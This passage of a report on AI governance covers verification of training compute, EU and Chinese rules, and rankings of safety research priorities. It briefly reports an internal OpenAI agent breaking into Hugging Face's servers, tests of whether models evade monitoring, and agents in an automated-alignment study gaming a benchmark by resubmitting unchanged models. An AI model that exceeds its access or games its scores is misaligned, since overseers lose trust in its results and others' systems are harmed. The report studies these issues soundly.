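These are closest to the concerns of the people who signed the letter, but also the easiest to manipulate. A company decides for itself what counts as "leading" a project or as safety work, and a low rate of blocked decisions may mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitors are lenient.

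No single measure is enough. Computation seems best as an easy first filter, with the threshold set low enough to catch too many models rather than too few. Tests of a model's abilities can then determine what its developer must do. Kaplan likewise favours combining measures, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, auditors inside the company, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor.

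### Checking a developer's figures

All of this assumes that a developer reports honestly. A regulator could check those reports using a data centre's operations, the developer's records or the chips themselves, but in each case the developer will want to keep its weights, data and methods secret.

**Data centres.** A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. From this it can calculate an upper limit on the computation the customer could have used for training, without inspecting any data. If a customer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of full speed, they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in total. At that rate, they could train the 70-billion-parameter model in 18 days, reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and reach 10²⁶ in 289. But rental records don't show whether the chips were training a model, serving customers or simulating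 the climate, and a developer can split its work between several cloud companies. Reuel and colleagues list classifying these workloads as an open problem.

Anthropic's disclosure also matters for international agreements. backslashN worries that plans to monitor the largest clusters will fail if smaller, unmonitored ones are enough to train a dangerous model. On the assumptions above, 1,000 chips reach 10²⁵ operations in 289 days. Inspectors would have to track clusters of that size, which are much more numerous than giant ones.

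**Records.** During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and computes a hash of each copy, a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the weights. The developer hands over the hashes as training proceeds, along with a record of the data and settings, so it can't change the history afterwards. Later, the verifier repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, and checks that each one produces the weights the developer recorded.

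If the developer has falsified 100 of the 1,000 stretches in a training run, repeating 29 random stretches gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false one and takes about 3% of the original computation. If only one stretch is false, the same check finds it 2.9% of the time. This low detection rate matters for poisoned data, because a few hundred documents can fit into a very small part of a run.

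Reuel and colleagues describe other obstacles. Repeating a training run does not give exactly the same numbers, nobody has built a neutral cluster that is trustworthy enough, and researchers have found ways to fake some kinds of proof with little compute. One well-known protocol also requires the developer to show the verifier its data, weights and code, which defeats much of the purpose. Even a perfect record covers only the training runs the developer discloses.

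**Chips.** The protected hardware that can guard weights can also sign a statement of which program it ran, with hashes of the program's inputs and outputs. The developer could then prove what a chip had done without handing over the data. In 2024, existing chips lacked the necessary firmware, and it was unclear whether the method could work at the largest scale without slowing training too much. Training with this method still works only on a small scale.

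| Means | What it could establish | What the verifier sees | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and chip counts | A ceiling on a customer's computation | Quantities only | Usable now, if cloud companies cooperate |
| Signal delays | That a chip is near a given place | Reply times | Early software; secure keys still needed |
| Repeated stretches of training | That a declared run happened as described | Some weights and data, unless the cluster hides them | Research |
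| Signed statements from chips | Which program ran | Hashes | Works for small training runs |
| Outside reviewers with internal access | How a company really works | Nearly everything relevant, in confidence | In use at a few companies |

The last row needs hardly any new technology, but readers must trust the reviewers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed a lot from the published version. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have shown competitors how to go faster. A cryptographic proof would not have solved this problem, because the explanation of the speed-up was the information Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

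### The European Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and restrict the model's sale in Europe. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so how far these powers apply inside a developer's laboratory is open to dispute. The model that hacked Hugging Face was internal, according to thezvi, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers it.

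However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers has clearly reached the real world. OpenAI could reply that it never meant to test the agent in those conditions.

If the exemption covers such cases, the law is weakest when a developer uses its newest models internally, which is the stage that worried the signatories of the July letter.

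### Pass marks in China

China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for generative AI, have been in force since August 2023 and apply when a company offers a service to the public in China. They exempt research and development that does not reach the public there. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

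TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, sets the pass marks for the assessment. It lists 31 risks and has the company draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank that covers them. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of sampled questions that it should answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

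Few entries in the research agendas are this definite. The requirement sets a measure and a level that a company has to reach, and the limit on unnecessary refusals stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. But a precise requirement can still target the wrong thing. The first risks on the list concern content that violates "core socialist values", including criticism that the state regards as subversive. Passing also provides little evidence about rare disasters, since a model may fail one question in ten and still pass.

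Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content, both visible and in the file's metadata. The tools for labeling content are not yet reliable enough to fully support this rule. Reuel and colleagues point out that anyone can strip metadata from a file, and that text watermarks are easier to defeat than those in images or sound.

Other guidance is voluntary and broader. The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, listed the risk of people losing control of AI systems, and the second version, published a year later, covers it in more detail. Yuan and colleagues barely touched on this risk in their chapter on governance, although their balance between development and security can still be seen in Chinese policy.

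### Standards that leave the level open

Risk-management standards cover how an organisation should deal with risks but mostly not how much risk it should accept. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts two general standards for developers of large models, one from the American standards agency NIST and one from the international body ISO. Its guidance follows NIST's four functions: govern (assign responsibilities), map (identify risks), measure, and manage (decide what to do).

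Barrett and colleagues say that, at a minimum, a developer should set thresholds for unacceptable risk, have testers attack the model, track important risks even when nobody can measure them yet, and revisit these steps before each major decision to continue. They also propose that each organisation take on the tasks for which it has much better information or abilities than others in the chain. In our example, the developer would test whether the model helps people make weapons, the supplier would test doses, and the hospital would check how its staff use the answers.

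That division of labour is sensible, and the attention to risks that can't yet be measured avoids a common fault of checklists. However, the guidance is voluntary, and the developer chooses its own threshold. Such a standard becomes binding only when a law, an insurer or a customer requires it, as a hospital could in its next contract.

### Missing tools or missing incentives?

Reuel and colleagues argue that officials often lack both the information to see where a rule is needed and the technical means to apply it. Government rules on chip exports and on labels for AI-generated text support this argument, since nobody can fully enforce either. The July letter includes a similar complaint about missing tools.

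But the same letter describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Amodei concluded in November that voluntary measures were not enough and that only legislation would secure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Many useful measures need no new technology. Developers already know how to keep logs, test a model before release and report incidents, and those who don't do these things are mostly not held back by technical obstacles.

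A simple calculation shows how the two views fit together. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

q × F > G

where q is the chance that the regulator catches a violation, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. Take a developer with a turnover of €20 billion that could save €150 million by skipping a required evaluation. The maximum European fine would be €600 million, so the developer has a reason to comply only if the chance of being caught is above 25%. Better tools raise q and tougher laws raise F, but if either is zero, the other achieves nothing.

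The chance of detecting a violation is close to zero for secret training runs, smuggled chips and agreements between rival countries, so research on verification is probably the best investment there. For ordinary testing and disclosure, a regulator with the right to inspect could already find most violations, but the legal duty or the will to enforce it is missing.

Some companies might gladly slow down if they could be sure that their rivals were doing the same. For them, reliable verification could be enough, even without a fine. It would not be enough for companies that would rather carry on while their rivals wait.

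Anthropic's own pause is a small example. Amodei announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. The objection is fair, but Anthropic could meet it without advanced cryptography by lodging its training schedule with an outside evaluator in advance and letting the evaluator compare the schedule with the company's cluster records. A rival in another country would probably want stronger proof, and the tools to provide it are not ready.

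## How priorities are ranked and which problems get worked on

Research on verification competes for money with research on poisoned data, unreliable agents and the other problems on the agendas. Most agendas list problems without ranking them, which gives funders little help in choosing among them. Two recent projects asked experts to score the problems, and the resulting rankings depend heavily on which criteria the projects used.

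### Three criteria, three winners

Importance is how much good solving a problem would do. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of money or work would produce. Cost-effectiveness compares the benefit with the effort, and may also take existing projects into account, because a newcomer adds less when many others already work on the problem.

Take a funder who can afford one of three projects, with these invented scores:

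| Project | Importance (1–5) | Tractability (1–5) | Effort (1–5) | Existing projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that protects weights from theft | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| A test for dose errors in children | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| A shared glossary of security terms | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The hardware ranks first on importance alone. If the funder multiplies importance by tractability, the dose test ranks first with 16, followed by the glossary with 15 and the hardware with 10. If the funder instead divides importance by effort × (existing projects + 1), the glossary ranks first with 3, followed by the dose test with 0.5 and the hardware with 0.2.

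### Fifty-three specialists and 105 research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran a survey that multiplied importance by tractability. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. They mainly approached authors of papers that they had chosen as examples of work in each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people responded. Each picked the categories they knew best and marked, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

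- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage).
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

An area's "promise" score is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating, with a maximum of 25. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them.

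| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
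| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 23 | Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 |
| 44 | Access control for model weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

Access control ranked joint third for importance but 44th for promise. Several other kinds of security engineering had similar gaps, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes for them, lasting two to five years. Theories of why deep learning works ranked near the bottom, partly because the questions used a two-year timeframe, on which a theory that takes 20 years to prevent a disaster would score poorly.

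The raters agreed most about evaluation, monitoring and detection, and disagreed most about ways of making systems safe. Three of the ten most disputed areas concern hardware and infrastructure security. It is probably easier to picture what $10 million of better tests would look like than to guess whether a tamper-proof chip would work.

The exact ranks mean little because each area received only about five assessments on average. The top area's importance score comes from three people, and if one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have dropped to sixth. Different people also rated different areas, so a group that scored generously could raise its own field's rank.

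Respondents also had a reason to give generous ratings. The survey told them that it would guide funders, then asked many of them whether $10 million would help a field they worked in. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal, but specialists would probably say that about their own subject anyway. The responses were anonymous, so nobody can check for this bias. The general enthusiasm for evaluation is more believable than any single rank, because it also appears in areas that 14 to 16 people rated.

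### The most important projects are often the hardest

Gekker and colleagues ranked security projects twice, by importance and by cost-effectiveness:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, assuming that all the projects on a problem contribute equally. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted importance scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of their scoring guide. In the invented example, this conversion would move the protective hardware from last to first on cost-effectiveness, with a score of 100/25 = 4, compared with 1.25 for the dose test and 1 for the glossary.

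| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Sharing intelligence on threats with AI developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Permission frameworks for agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-level red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Hub of security guides and training material | 8.75 | 2.29 |

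Of the individual projects, only auditing protocols scored in the top ten on both measures. Irregular observes that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out. The cost-effectiveness list mostly ranks projects by how easy they are, because importance varies by a factor of about five among the 20 projects with published scores, while the formula's denominator varies by a factor of more than 400.

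A single vote put the resource hub at the top of that list. The published average and spread are possible only if 12 people scored the hub and exactly one gave it the highest mark. If that person had given it a 4, its importance score would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to 0.33, too low for the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

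The finding on confidential computing is more robust. Both panels rated it as very important and relatively hard, and Gekker's experts disagreed less about its importance than about that of almost any other project. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights may have influenced both groups, but a government with a large budget could reasonably start with confidential computing. A small team with six months would do better to write part of an auditing protocol.

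### How well do experts judge research?

Both rankings assume that experienced researchers can tell a better project from a worse one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether researchers at least agree with one another. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Each proposal went to four of the recruits, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair.

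| Judgements compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| After discussion, strong confidence only | 68% |
| Final benchmark of 92 pairs | 77% |

A coin toss would give 50%. Discussion helped only when the researchers were also confident. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart out of five. The 77% therefore applies to the easy cases, and the 53% is probably a better estimate for a funder choosing between two decent proposals.

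This may be too hard on the experts. A reader of the LessWrong post *TASTE* worked out that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Proposals from a single model may also be unusually similar in quality, and averaging over many raters removes some random error. But agreement doesn't show that researchers are right, since they can share the same mistaken fashion.

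Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know of relevant earlier work, both of which talking can fix. In 23% they had different expectations, for instance about whether a technique would generalise. In another 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. A funder can remove much of the last kind of disagreement by announcing in advance how it will weigh the three, although someone still has to choose the weighting.

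Having a model set priorities would not help yet. In tests by Baig and colleagues, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and nearly all the others did no better than chance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote based on papers available in 2025, with research published in 2026. The models used a field's tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches its researchers chose. In blind reviews, experts marked the models' proposals down most for their chance of success.

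### What researchers publish and what funders ask for

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI by five leading companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 as research on safety or reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes areas of actual use, such as medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation and hallucinations.

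A hospital can find plenty of research on how a model behaves in a laboratory, but much less on what happens once doctors rely on it. Strauss and colleagues blame this gap on commercial incentives and limited access to data. The companies that develop the models hold records of how people use them, and have little reason to publish findings that could hurt sales.

Strauss and colleagues' count will have missed some high-stakes papers because they searched for them by keyword in titles and abstracts. It also could not include research that companies keep private, and it ends before most of the recent work on agents. Hossain and colleagues' newer review of agent security found a similar neglect of what agents actually do.

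The expert survey would not have revealed this gap because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and social questions. Respondents could not vote for research on how hospital staff use an assistant.

Some funders tie their money to a list of problems. In one call for proposals, Open Philanthropy cites the first *International AI Safety Report* on the lack of clear standards and rigorous evaluations. It offers grants, typically of $200,000 to $5 million, for work on the challenges listed in the call. O'Brien and colleagues describe another Open Philanthropy call, which set aside $40 million for 21 research areas, an average of $1.9 million per area. That average is about a fifth of the sum the survey asked experts to imagine.

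Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a funding programme called the Alignment Project, which presents research areas as specific problems and gives a reason for solving each. One problem is to build benchmarks for reward models, which score another model's answers during training, that cover tasks with no single checkable answer, such as giving research advice. Calls for proposals like these probably influence what people study more than another survey would, because applicants write their proposals to fit them.

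### The case for specifying more

If funders and researchers follow the lists, the lists should perhaps state their problems more exactly. The argument goes like this:

1. Researchers make the fastest progress when they can measure whether an idea worked.
2. Many problems on the agendas lack a measure only because nobody has built one.
3. An agenda that supplies measures will therefore lead to more progress than one that supplies topics.

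Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the best evidence for the first premise in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents try to fix ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection and privacy violations. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on an open-weight model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. The agents shared results and continued for up to 48 hours.

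On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that resists 60% of jailbreaks before training and 80% afterwards has closed half the gap to full resistance. Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one benchmark from the agents.

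The best-scoring method improved the score on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average.

The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The agents also didn't eliminate the failures. In runs on sycophancy that tested parts of the set-up, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so even modest gains are cheap once a benchmark exists.

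The method may also work on leading models. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared about 2,400 training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% in an automated audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training.

The experiment also shows how a specification can go wrong. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so an agenda that set a single metric for each problem would achieve little. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

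The second premise is weaker. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a benchmark. Other research tasks are hard even for people to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research on such tasks could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices, leaving developers confident in a model they had failed to align.

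### Do measurable problems crowd out important ones?

If results come fastest where a benchmark exists, ambitious researchers and impatient funders will favor those areas. The survey's definition of tractability builds in the same preference by requiring "measurable" progress, so an area without a measure will tend to score badly however much it matters. This is more worrying because Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability, which means a field can spend years improving scores that are poor measures of safety.

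*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) checks three of the five problems from 2016 against real failures. Its example for safe exploration is companies testing self-driving cars on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The failure looks technical, because the software did not recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. But the human operator was looking at a phone, and Uber's managers rarely reviewed operators' behaviour, although they could. American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

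The example given of scalable oversight, where checking is too expensive to do often, is IBM's Watson. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and published studies. A new drug then changed the treatment of some lung cancers, based on trials with 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors rewrote their guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Doctors never trusted the tool enough to use it on patients, and the project closed.

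Raji and Dobbe chose Netflix as their example of side effects. The company had released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and a lawsuit accused it of exposing subscribers' private information. In the 2016 example of a cleaning robot, the designers don't want the robot to break the vase, whereas Netflix gained from a practice that put other people at risk. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been so willing to compromise without a law protecting video records.

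They conclude that researchers should derive safety problems from real cases, pay attention to everyday engineering practice, and involve the people a system affects. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) later made a similar criticism of the *International AI Safety Report*.

These cases show that a technical description can miss the main cause of an accident, but not that technical research diverted people from better work, which three selected cases could hardly establish. The figures from Strauss and colleagues are consistent with such a diversion, but lack of access to data would explain them too.

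The Uber case partly supports the other side, because an inspector could measure how many test drives a manager reviewed or how quickly someone acted when an operator picked up a phone. The 2016 agenda left such things out because of its choice of subject, not because they couldn't be measured. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to be careful about which problems to specify than to leave them vague.

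That warning becomes more important as AI agents get better at optimising whatever score people give them. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best methods. They also propose a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. A hospital could supply its near-misses, so that research started from what had gone wrong on the wards rather than from problems that already had benchmarks. The tool would not help in a case like Netflix's, where the company and its customers wanted different things.
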